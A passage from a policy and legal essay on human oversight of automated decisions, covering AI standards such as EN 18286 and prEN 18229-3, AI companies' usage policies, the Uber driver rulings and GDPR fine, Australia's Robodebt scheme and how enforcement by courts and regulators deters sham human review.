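Taken literally, this second view would forbid automatic emergency brakes and a ship's missile defences, which save lives because they don't wait for human approval. It is more convincing if "review" includes examining the rule beforehand, stopping the system and correcting its results afterwards. A deployer that can do none of these should not delegate the decision. The first view is also too strong, because the experiment tested people on dozens of quick, repetitive requests. It doesn't show that they would do as badly with three important decisions a day and an hour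 for each.

The right kind of oversight therefore depends largely on whether a decision can wait and whether anyone can undo the harm. Most of a coding agent's commands are easy to undo, so automated checks and a review of the finished work are usually enough. The decision to intercept an incoming missile can't wait, so commanders have to test and approve the rule for firing in advance. A strike on a fixed building is irreversible, but it can usually wait at least long enough for someone to look at a recent photograph.

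Checking each target before striking it is more practical than the pace of the Iran campaign suggests. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but each could get a longer review because analysts can work in parallel and can check buildings before a war begins without giving up surprise. If checking one site against current imagery took four hours, 100 analysts could check 1,000 sites in a 40-hour week. A force with only 30 analysts could check 300 and leave the other 700 off the first day's list.

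## Setting the norm through standards and company policies

A commander planning a strike, an agency refusing benefits and an employer rejecting applicants can each decide how much checking is enough. To judge that decision, an outsider needs a norm that the decision-maker did not write. Laws seldom define such a norm in detail. Article 14 of the AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system, but doesn't specify how a developer can show that they can. Much of the detail comes from technical standards and the terms on which AI companies sell access to their models.

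A standard is a document that sets out requirements or advice agreed by a committee of experts. ISO and the IEC publish international standards, and CEN and CENELEC publish European ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes frameworks with a similar purpose. Following any of these documents is voluntary unless something else, such as a law or contract, requires it.

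### How a voluntary document comes to bind

The EU has the most formal mechanism. Once the European Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system complying with it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which then have to disprove conformity. A developer may ignore the standard, but it then has to build and defend its own argument that its system meets each requirement.

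The AI Act lets developers of most listed systems, including hiring tools, assess their own conformity. Biometric systems generally need an outside assessment unless the developer has fully applied harmonised standards.

Elsewhere, a standard usually becomes binding through a contract. A city buying software for its benefits office can require suppliers to comply with a standard as a condition of the tender, and a supplier that ignores the standard has broken its contract. Few buyers can inspect every supplier, so they ask for a certificate from an auditing company. Insurers can also ask for a certificate before they agree to cover a developer, and charge more if it has none.

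Courts can also use a standard to measure reasonable care, though they don't have to accept it as sufficient. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm. Working radios would have brought them weather warnings, but few tug owners supplied radios at the time. The court still held the tugs' owner liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An employer that followed a recognised AI standard therefore has good evidence of care, but a court may find that the standard itself was too weak.

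Some legislators give standards more weight than that. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to a company that finds its own violation through internal review and otherwise substantially complies with NIST's framework. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports a similar defence under Colorado's new law. The 2024 law it replaced had one too, so employers should check that the defence is in the new statute before relying on it.

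### Having a process and getting results

Most existing standards cover only whether an organisation has a process for overseeing its AI, though a standard can also cover whether the oversight catches errors.

The best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which sets requirements for an AI management system: a policy, assigned roles, risk assessments, internal audits and steps for improvement. Auditors can certify an organisation against it. BSI, the British standards body, sells this certification, and its staff compared the standard with a newer European one, EN 18286, in the webinar *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026). They said that ISO/IEC 42001 is about whether an organisation governs its AI responsibly, while EN 18286 is about whether a developer's quality management ensures that each of its systems complies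 with the AI Act throughout its life. ISO/IEC 42001 also lets an organisation select which controls apply to it, and has no counterpart to the Act's duties to report serious incidents and communicate with authorities.

A software company can hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even if a customer's recruiters catch only five of 100 errors deliberately planted in the company's hiring tool. The auditor examines how the software company manages AI, and the recruiters work for the customer. Certifying the customer too wouldn't guarantee a better result, because the standard sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A buyer who cares about the quality of human review should ask for test results along with the certificate and check which products and offices the certificate covers.

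ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on impact assessment, the process of working out how a system may affect individuals, groups and society. ISO (2025) recommends repeating the assessment from design through to use after sale. A benefits agency that followed it would have to consider, for instance, what happens to a tenant whose rent support stops by mistake. But because the standard is only guidance, it sets no requirements that an organisation could fail to meet.

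The same will be true of ISO/IEC 42105, on human oversight. Members were voting on a draft in February 2026, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, first published in January 2023, is free and voluntary. It divides AI risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Under "govern", an organisation defines who is responsible for overseeing its AI systems, and under "map" it defines, assesses and documents how that oversight will work. The framework sets no pass mark and NIST issues no certificates, so its legal force comes from the contracts and statutes that refer to it.

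| Text | Subject | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management system | Requirements for an organisation | Published 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Impact assessment | Guidance | Published May 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Human oversight | Guidance | Draft; ballot in February 2026 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Managing AI risks | Voluntary framework | Published January 2023 |
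| EN 18286 | Quality management | Requirements for developers, applied to each system | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging and transparency | Requirements | Draft; reached public enquiry in spring 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Requirements | Draft; public enquiry ended October 2026 |

### From a draft to the Official Journal

The letters "prEN" mark a draft European standard. A draft has to pass through six stages before it can create a presumption of conformity:

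1. **Request.** The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write standards on specified parts of a law. It first did so for AI in 2023 and issued a new request in 2025.
2. **Drafting.** Experts write the text in a joint committee called JTC 21. Commission officials attend and advise on the law, but do not draft.
3. **Enquiry.** National standards bodies vote on the draft and send comments. Members of the public can comment too.
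4. **Formal vote.** The national bodies vote on the revised text, and CEN and CENELEC publish it if it passes.
5. **Assessment.** The Commission checks the text against the law and a list of criteria. For example, the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and the tests should be reproducible.
6. **Citation.** The Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption begins. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, after which the Commission may restrict or withdraw the citation.

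EN 18286 was the first AI Act standard to get through all six stages, and it nearly failed at the third, the enquiry, which closed at the end of January 2026. ETUC reports that too few national bodies supported the draft, whether counted singly or weighted by population, and that national bodies and others sent 1,288 comments. The committee set aside five days in London in March to go through disputed changes. The formal vote closed on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced publication in July. The Commission cited the standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

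CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that allows other drafts to go straight to publication without a formal vote if they pass their enquiry. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version. This saves months, but a text could acquire legal force before the committee fixes known problems.

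#### What EN 18286 adds

EN 18286 is also a management standard, but it requires evidence for each system. Naderi and colleagues list testing, data management, technical documentation, monitoring after sale and incident reporting among its additions to ISO/IEC 42001. EN 18286 defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, including those on fundamental rights, whereas ordinary quality management defines it as satisfying customers and other interested parties. Employers might be satisfied with a hiring tool that marks down career breaks, but their satisfaction would not count as quality under EN 18286.

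The presumption extends only to what a standard covers. A developer that complies with EN 18286 cannot use the presumption to show that people can effectively oversee its system, which is a separate requirement. The effect on quality management is also unclear, because the European Commission's 2025 request described the presumption as reaching Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, whereas the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17. Developers should therefore read the decision that cites the standard to see exactly which requirements the presumption covers.

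#### What a certificate is worth

Companies that sell certificates have a reason to overstate the certificates' legal value. On 23 July 2026, BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) described the British edition of EN 18286 as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". Two days earlier, BSI had told customers in a webinar that the Commission had not yet cited the standard. The Commission did not cite it until almost twelve weeks after the announcement.

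The webinar slides also state that any developer or deployer of a high-risk system in the EU will need a third-party conformity assessment. That is wrong, because developers of most listed systems can do the assessment themselves, and the Act does not require deployers to get one.

Naderi and colleagues acknowledge that developers whose systems are not high-risk can also be certified, even though most of the legal duties behind the standard don't apply to them. They warn that unless the certificate clearly declares what it covers, the quality it certifies "collapses toward an empty statement". They see the standard's value for these companies in the working methods it teaches. That is a reasonable defence of the standard, but it gives customers little reason to treat the certificate as proof that a system is safe.

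### The drafts on logging and human oversight

#### Logging

In February 2026, the draft European standard prEN 18229-1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight. Human oversight has since become a separate draft, Part 3. The logging draft went to enquiry in the spring, around the time an international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final draft. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes the international text as laying the technical foundations and the European one as linking them to the AI Act.

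Both texts are about what an AI system records, so an employer still has to make sure its recruiters write down their own reasons.

#### Human oversight

DIN, the German standards body, published the English text of prEN 18229-3 in August 2026. According to the table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft follows much the same order as a sensible design process. It starts with risk scenarios and the time available to react, with separate clauses for overload and for cases where nobody could intervene in real time. It then sets out functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for moving the system into a safe state.

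The draft has three categories of oversight: retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. None requires a person to approve every decision before it takes effect. Only the part on remote biometric identification has a clause on using technical means to prevent unreviewed outputs from being released. A developer could therefore probably comply with the standard while selling a benefits system that refuses applicants before any person has checked the decision, although the agency using it would still have to comply with the GDPR.

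Two clauses could make a real difference:

- **Limits on what developers leave to deployers.** The draft sets conditions for measures that the deployer has to carry out, and limits the residual risk involved. Suppose a hiring tool misreads CVs that run to two pages. Its developer might find it cheaper to write "recruiters must check every CV" in the instructions than to repair the software. A strict limit would force the developer to make the repair first.
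- **Testing for automation bias.** Besides a clause on making reviewers aware of automation bias, the draft has one on testing for it. If that clause requires developers to show how often people follow wrong outputs, a warning on the screen would no longer be enough.

How much they achieve will depend on the detail. The two clauses on automation bias and their heading fit on one page of a document of about 29 pages. A developer will presumably also test the system with its own participants, who may do better than caseworkers do in their ordinary work.

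A further difficulty is that, according to the European Commission, a harmonised standard should set requirements for a product's design and properties, not for a company's competence or resources. That makes sense for a toy or a lift, but human review depends heavily on the deployer's staffing, and a product standard can hardly set a maximum caseload for a benefits office. It could still affect caseloads indirectly. If the developer tests the system with reviewers who have 12 minutes a case, it can state that figure in the instructions, which the AI Act obliges deployers to follow.

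The enquiry on prEN 18229-3, the oversight standard, ended on 7 October 2026. EN 18286 was cited in the Official Journal about eight and a half months after its enquiry ended. At the same pace, prEN 18229-3 would be cited in June 2027, a little over five months before the high-risk duties begin to apply to listed systems.

### What AI companies require of their customers

Developers of general-purpose models also set rules in their usage policies, which customers accept when they sign up. These rules apply even in countries with no AI law.

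OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibits automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including employment, housing, credit, insurance, education, migration and law enforcement. Google's December 2024 policy prohibits automated decisions that materially harm individual rights in high-risk fields, such as employment, health care and social welfare, unless a human supervises them.

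Anthropic's policy of September 2025 is more specific about the reviewer. In fields such as law, health care, insurance, finance, employment and housing, a qualified professional must review the advice or decision before it becomes final, and the customer must disclose that it uses AI. Anthropic limited these requirements to consumer-facing uses, so it is unclear whether they cover a ranking that only a recruiter sees. All three companies revise their policies from time to time, so customers may need to check for later versions.

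OpenAI and Google did not define human review or supervision in those versions, so a recruiter who clicks through 480 rejections in half an hour has arguably reviewed them. The developers look for misuse, mostly with automated tools, and can close a customer's account, but they see only what passes through the model. A request to rank 500 CVs looks the same whether a person will read all of them or none. To find out, a developer would have to inspect the customer's records, and none of the three policies included a promise to do so routinely.

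A rejected applicant usually can't enforce the policy either, because the contract is between the employer and the developer. The policy may still help the applicant in court, since an employer that broke the developer's rule on human review will struggle to argue that it took reasonable care.

The policies also matter under the AI Act, because a developer avoids the duty to help customers with new high-risk uses only if it clearly ruled those uses out. A policy that allows hiring decisions with human review doesn't rule out that use. A developer that permits such uses could at least ask customers in the listed fields who reviews the outputs, how long they spend on each one and how often they override the system. Customers could easily give false answers, but the developer would have a record of them.

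### California's SB 813 and outside verification

Inspectors independent of the developer and the deployer could fill part of this gap. Mills reports that California enacted Senate Bill 813 in 2026 and became the first state to certify independent organisations that verify AI companies' safety claims. In September, Governor Newsom also ordered state agencies to recommend new AI safety plans, which Mills expects to include external evaluators and independent verification of companies' safety frameworks.

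As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against some injury claims. Mills mentions the certification of verifiers but not this defence, so developers should check whether the enacted text includes it.

By this description, the law covers the claims AI companies make but would not cover how a landlord or an employer reviews a model's outputs. Another state could adapt the idea by approving testers who visit deployers, plant errors among real cases, and publish how often reviewers catch the errors and how often they wrongly flag correct outputs.

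How well such a scheme works would depend on who chooses the verifier. If companies can pick from competing verifiers and pay them directly, each verifier has a reason to be lenient. State certification of verifiers helps only if the state rechecks some of their work and removes those that miss obvious faults.

A defence against lawsuits would encourage companies to take part, but injured people could then lose compensation because a verifier was careless. It would be safer to let courts treat the verifier's report as evidence that the company took care, which an injured person could rebut.

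### Who writes the standards, and who can read them

The Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that harmonised standards form part of EU law. Private organisations write these standards in committees whose minutes are confidential. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, complained about this to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts on JTC 21, make consultants disclose their clients, and open the committee's minutes and working documents to the public. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September (Anjinho, 2025).

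#### The weight of industry

The complaint called the committee "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". The Commission cited a survey of the committee and replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. According to ETUC, 146 of the 195 eligible participants answered the survey. We can't tell from it who has the majority, because more than half of the respondents could be as few as 74 people. If everyone who didn't answer worked for industry, those 74 would be 38% of the whole committee.

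The number of experts is a poor measure of influence, because a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting and draft every amendment. An "independent" consultant may also have industry clients, which is why the complaint asked for their names. The Commission could not supply them because the committee's online platform shows it only which national body appointed each expert.

The Commission also defends industry's role by arguing that companies have the technical knowledge and will have to use the standards. This argument is persuasive for deciding the format of a log, but much less so for deciding how many wrongful refusals are acceptable.

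Other interests are also represented. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group that wrote EN 18286, and ETUC leads a group on inclusiveness. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* says that experts from the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The EU gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of all kinds. But the Commission accepts that such groups still struggle with the length of the process and the cost of taking part.

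#### Paying to read the rules

DIN sells the draft on human oversight from €105.20 and lists the international draft on the same subject, *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025), from €74.40. ISO charges 181 Swiss francs for the 39 pages of ISO/IEC 42005. These prices won't deter a software company, but they add up for a tenants' group that wants to compare several texts.

In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* that an overriding public interest justified disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, but only once it has cited them. It argues that drafts and minutes have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards through their national members.

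The Commission's distinction may be legally sound, but it gives the public a right to read the text only once the text is hard to change. The Commission points out that anyone can review and comment on a draft during the enquiry. Some national bodies make this easier than others. Greece's, for example, put CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) online for public comment.

#### Value judgements in technical language

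A committee that sets a pass mark for automation bias also has to decide how many people may lose a benefit because a reviewer trusted the machine, and how much money an agency should spend to prevent it. The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, similarly covers how to achieve an "acceptable level of risk", a phrase that doesn't specify who has to accept the risk.

The Commission replies that it checks every standard against the law before citing it, and that Parliament and the member states can object. If a standard proves inadequate, the Commission can also write its own "common specifications", though it told the Ombudsman it had no plans to do so. These safeguards protect against a standard that contradicts the AI Act, but they are weaker where the Act sets no rule, as with pass marks, because the Commission says it may not interfere with technical content that fits the law.

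Legislators can't write every test themselves, and a pass mark fixed in a statute might soon be out of date. A committee could instead specify how to measure automation bias and let the Commission or national regulators set the pass mark, which they would have to justify publicly.

#### The Ombudsman's decision

In an April letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), European Ombudsman Anjinho wrote that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the committee and tries to include different groups. She considered the lack of public access to minutes and membership a significant open issue. The Court had ruled on finished standards but had not decided whether the public interest also extends to the papers from their drafting.

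The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November and found no maladministration by the Commission. Two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reported that Anjinho had still asked for more openness about how the standards are developed. Her requests do not bind the Commission, which must decide how far to press CEN and CENELEC.

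## Enforcing accountability and human review

A standard or usage policy does little for a rejected applicant if nobody checks whether the employer followed it. Courts and regulators can check, but they start at a disadvantage because only the deployer knows what its reviewers did. An enforcer needs four things:

- **A trigger.** A complaint, an audit or an incident has to bring the case to someone's attention. People who don't know that software assessed them rarely complain.
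- **Access to records.** The enforcer has to see the logs, caseloads and instructions themselves, since a company's description of its review process may be too flattering.
- **A rule on proof.** Someone has to lose if the records don't show whether the review was real.
- **A remedy.** It can be compensation, a fine, an order to change the process or a penalty for an individual.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

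The drivers who sued Uber over their closed accounts lost at first. According to the law firm De Clercq, the Amsterdam District Court relied on Uber's own description of its two-person review when it accepted that there had been meaningful human intervention.

The Court of Appeal heard much the same explanation and in April 2023 asked for evidence. According to WageIndicator, Uber had no examples or figures of drivers whom the risk team had contacted after a first warning and whose cases the team had then decided based on the conversation. The taxi trade publication TaxiPoint reports that Uber had not made the reviewers' qualifications clear either. Uber's own documents also counted against it. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) explains that Uber's privacy statement described closing accounts for fraud as an automated decision, and that its messages to drivers did not mention any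 specific conduct.

The two courts reached opposite results mainly because the second wanted proof of what the reviewers had done. Uber could probably have won by producing a few case files in which an employee had cleared a driver the software had flagged.

On the same day, the court decided two related cases about access to information, one brought by six Uber drivers and the other by three drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company. The finding that human review was only symbolic concerned Uber. Ola lost because it had wrongly refused to give its drivers information such as their "fraud probability score" and how it allocated rides. Both companies argued that such information was a trade secret. According to Fountain Court Chambers (2023), whose barrister Jacob Turner advised the drivers' side, the court considered withholding the information disproportionate, given the effect of unexplained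 dismissals on drivers.

The legal scholar Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, calls the rulings a partial victory, because the court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. This creates a circular problem. A driver may need the explanation to show that the human review was a sham, but is entitled to it only if the review was a sham. The drivers avoided this problem because the court expected Uber to show that its review was real.

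In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had still not given two drivers, from the UK and Portugal, the information they had won in court. Uber had only supplied more detail about its human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic. Uber owed the drivers €4,000 for each day of delay, and the total had reached €584,000, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a press release from ADCU, the union that supported them. Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* reported that the judge refused to cap the payments because they could give Uber "sufficient incentive" to comply.

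### The fine of €824,990,000

A much larger case began in France, where 171 Uber drivers turned to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. It complained to the French data protection authority (CNIL) in 2020 and extended the complaint in 2021, according to CNIL's announcement, *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023, for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in 2024, for transferring their data outside the EU.

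On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority announced a third fine, of €824,990,000, for conduct between 2018 and 2022. It found that Uber's software had made three kinds of decision without any human involvement:

- temporary suspension for suspected fraud;
- temporary suspension for low customer ratings;
- permanent closure of accounts for persistently low ratings.

It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. Only Meta has received a larger GDPR fine, of €1.2 billion.

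Uber has appealed the fine. In *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling reported for Reuters that Uber says its policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions. The company also says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it has never automated permanent closures. It considers the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

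The count of 126 drivers covers only one year out of five and leaves out drivers whom Uber suspended for suspected fraud. According to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026), the regulator has not published its own total. Outsiders therefore don't know how many drivers were affected, so they can't judge the fine by dividing it by 126, which gives an absurd-sounding €6.5 million or so per driver.

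The appeal may therefore depend on two questions. The parties disagree about what happened in the permanent closures, so Uber's records from the time will matter. For brief suspensions, Uber may argue that the effect on drivers was too small for the GDPR's prohibition to apply. A driver who pays weekly rent for a car could reasonably answer that losing a few days' income is significant.

In one respect the regulator had an easier case than the drivers who sued in Amsterdam, because it found no human involvement at all, whereas the drivers had to contend with a two-person team's involvement. The fine is therefore a poor guide to how a regulator would treat a company whose employees click through 300 files a day.

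### Does a late fine deter or repair?

The fine came six years after the complaint, and the appeal could take years more. To see what such a delay does to deterrence, consider a company deciding whether to pay for reviewers. If it cares only about money, it will compare their cost with the expected fine:

*p* × *F* / (1 + *r*)^*t*,

where *p* is the chance of having to pay, *F* the fine, *r* the annual discount rate and *t* the number of years until payment. With a 10% chance of an €825 million fine in eight years and a discount rate of 8%, the expected fine is worth about €45 million today. That would pay 900 reviewers for one year at €50,000 each. A company that could save more than this by leaving them out would still expect to come out ahead.

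The real chance may be much lower than 10%. Rijo cites statistics showing that the Netherlands imposed fines in 0.03% of cases between 2018 and 2023. He also cites a May 2026 analysis of €7.1 billion in GDPR fines, which found that close to 40% of the total had been annulled in court or was still under challenge. The GDPR also limits how far a fine can be raised. It allows at most 4% of turnover, and Uber's fine was already about 1.85% of its 2025 turnover of roughly €44.5 billion.

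Companies also care about their reputation, and other platforms now have an example of the consequences automated suspensions can have. The European Data Protection Board reports that Uber has stopped the violations, but not when or why. The investigation may have influenced Uber more than the fine, which is not yet final.

The fine goes to the Dutch state, so drivers who want compensation have to sue. Sterling reported that PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action.

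Another group has already sued Uber, alleging that software decides drivers' pay and allocates rides without human involvement. The suit covers about 241,000 drivers, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*. MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026) reported that Uber has categorically rejected the allegations.

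WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a court-published summary, gives the consultancy Oxera's preliminary estimate of drivers' losses. In the Dutch data, 48% of drivers came to earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. In the UK data, 66.7% did, losing an average of £5,337 a year. The claimants commissioned the estimate, and the data come from drivers who requested access to their records and may not be typical. Some drivers did not lose income, and a court would have to decide who is owed what. But the claimants could hardly have attempted an estimate without the right of access.

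### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is one of the best-documented cases of an agency removing people from a decision, because a Royal Commission (a public inquiry that can compel evidence) examined it in detail. The scheme used simple arithmetic rather than AI.

#### How averaging created debts

People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office's records usually showed only what an employer had paid them over a whole year. The scheme spread that sum evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the average with the earnings they had reported.

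Suppose Mia earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her annual pay of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so it looks as if she concealed A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, the system calculates a debt of

13 × 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$150) = A$5,525.

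Mia owes nothing. The method is reliable only for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, and people who move in and out of work often don't.

Before Robodebt, staff usually investigated such discrepancies themselves, for instance by asking an employer for payroll records. Under the scheme, recipients had to find payslips that could be several years old. If they didn't reply or had no payslips, the system used the average. From 2016 it could often raise a debt without any officer examining the case. The agency had done about 20,000 of these reviews a year, and under the scheme it did as many as 20,000 a week.

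When Australia's Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them.

#### Why nobody stopped it sooner

In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department advised officials that using averages in this way was not consistent with the law. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in favour of people who challenged their debts. The agency neither appealed nor changed the scheme. Other recipients could not rely on the rulings because the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level.

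The Commonwealth Ombudsman also investigated in 2017, but the Royal Commission found that officials had set out to mislead and impede the office. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and the agency then recalculated it as zero, which left the court no debt to rule on. The government conceded in November 2019, in a case brought by another recipient, Deanna Amato.

Many people complained, but their complaints failed because the agency could settle each one separately and controlled most of what the Ombudsman saw. Australian law already required the government to prove that a debt existed, but in practice its letters left recipients to disprove it. This requirement protected only people who reached a tribunal or court.

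#### Who paid and who was punished

The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its July 2023 report. It found that Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to Cabinet as a minister and later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled about whether the scheme needed new legislation. Morrison rejected the finding.

The government refunded the money it had collected and agreed to two settlements, all at taxpayers' expense. The first was for A$112 million, including legal costs. In September 2025, after the inquiry had uncovered new evidence, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, or about A$1,100 each if shared equally among 433,000 people.

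In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Those still in the service received penalties such as reprimands, fines and demotions, but no one was dismissed. The process could not penalise those who had left. In February 2025 the National Anti-Corruption Commission reversed its refusal to investigate six people the Royal Commission had referred to it.

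A fine like Uber's would have made little sense against this agency, because one part of the state would have paid another. Refunds helped the recipients much more, and the inquiry established what officials had known. But neither could stop the scheme while it was running. A court order in 2017 suspending all debts based on averages would have spared people nearly three years of these debts.

### Powers under the AI Act and Colorado's law

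European regulators will gain further powers when the AI Act's duties for listed high-risk systems begin to apply on 2 December 2027. Market surveillance authorities in each member state can demand technical documentation, data and, under stricter conditions, source code. They can also order a developer to correct a system or withdraw it from the market.

| | GDPR | AI Act, high-risk uses | Colorado |
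|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Data protection authorities and courts | Market surveillance authorities | Attorney General only |
| Can affected people sue under it? | Yes | It creates no right to compensation | No |
| Maximum fine for failures of human review | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Attorney General can act after 60 days to cure |
| Position in December 2026 | In force | Main duties begin in December 2027 | Takes effect in January 2027; enforcement paused |

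The GDPR and the AI Act both cap fines at either a fixed amount or a percentage of turnover. The higher of the two is the limit for a large company, but the AI Act uses the lower one for small companies. The AI Act reserves its highest fines, of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, for prohibited practices. Both laws let member states decide how far regulators can fine public authorities, so a benefits agency may face no fine in some countries.

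The AI Act creates two new ways for an investigation to start. Anyone can complain to an authority about a suspected breach, and developers must report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. But the Act only requires deployers to keep automatic logs for six months, and the Dutch regulator announced its fine four years after the conduct it examined ended. At that pace, a deployer could lawfully delete the most important evidence long before a regulator asked for it.

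Enforcement of Colorado's law depends on the Attorney General. Staney notes that the law gives companies 60 days to cure a violation and creates no new private right to sue. As of 3 December 2026, a court order prevented the Attorney General from enforcing the law until two weeks after a judge rules on xAI's challenge. The law is still due to take effect on 1 January, so employers would be unwise to treat the pause as a repeal. Claims under existing discrimination laws can also continue.

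A cure period works well for failures that a company can put right. A small employer that forgot to send notices can start sending them, and nobody gains much from a penalty. But it doesn't work well for someone like Dana, the dispatcher whose CV the software misread, because an employer that starts reviewing applications properly in March cannot give her the job it filled in January. Before treating a violation as cured, the Attorney General could ask for more, such as a new review of everyone the faulty process rejected. Otherwise employers have little reason to check their process before the Attorney General first writes to them.

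### Lawsuits or regulators?

Private claimants don't need a regulator's permission to sue, so they can act when it is short of staff or unwilling. The Amsterdam lawsuit produced a ruling on sham review three years before the regulator announced its fine, and two drivers became entitled to penalty payments. In the health insurance cases, a lawsuit also forced UnitedHealth to hand over internal information.

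But lawsuits are a poor way to find problems. The drivers had a union and knew they had lost their accounts, while a job applicant who never hears back has neither advantage. A deployer can also pay off the few people who sue and leave the system unchanged, much as the Australian agency did with Masterton's debt.

Regulators can demand records without proving harm to a particular person, and their orders can protect people who never complained. But they choose which cases to pursue and may take years over each. If only a regulator can enforce a law, as in Colorado, a change of priorities or a court order can stop enforcement altogether.

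The two routes work better together because a regulator can establish for everyone how a system worked, and affected people can then use its findings to claim their individual losses. This requires the regulator to publish enough detail, including how many people the system affected and in which periods. The Dutch authority has not published a number of affected drivers, so Uber's figure of 126 drivers is the only official-sounding one in the debate.

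Here is how the main remedies compare:

| Remedy | Example | What it did for affected people |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | €824,990,000 against Uber | No direct payment |
| Daily penalty for disobeying a court | €584,000 against Uber | Payable to two drivers; pressure to explain |
| Refund and compensation | Robodebt | Returned their money, years later |
| Discipline of individuals | 12 Robodebt officials | No payment; some personal accountability |

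People who challenge an AI decision often want their account reinstated, their record corrected or a new decision by a competent reviewer. These remedies are most useful early, before a driver has found other work or an employer has filled the post, so there is a good case for letting courts and regulators order them provisionally while they investigate.

### Higher fines or a different burden of proof?

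Legislators who want stronger enforcement tend to reach for larger fines. Changing who has to prove that review was real can achieve as much. Ignoring delay, the expected penalty for a sham review is

chance that someone brings a case × chance that the case succeeds × penalty.

Suppose one in 20 sham review processes leads to a case, the penalty is €10 million, and claimants win one case in five when they have to prove that the review was a sham. The expected penalty is €100,000. If the deployer has to prove that its review was real, and four in five sham processes fail that test, the expected penalty rises to €400,000. To get the same result without changing the burden of proof, the legislature would have to raise the penalty to €40 million.

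The deployer also holds most of the evidence and can prepare for the question by keeping good logs. Colorado's presumption that a score influenced the decision works partly this way.

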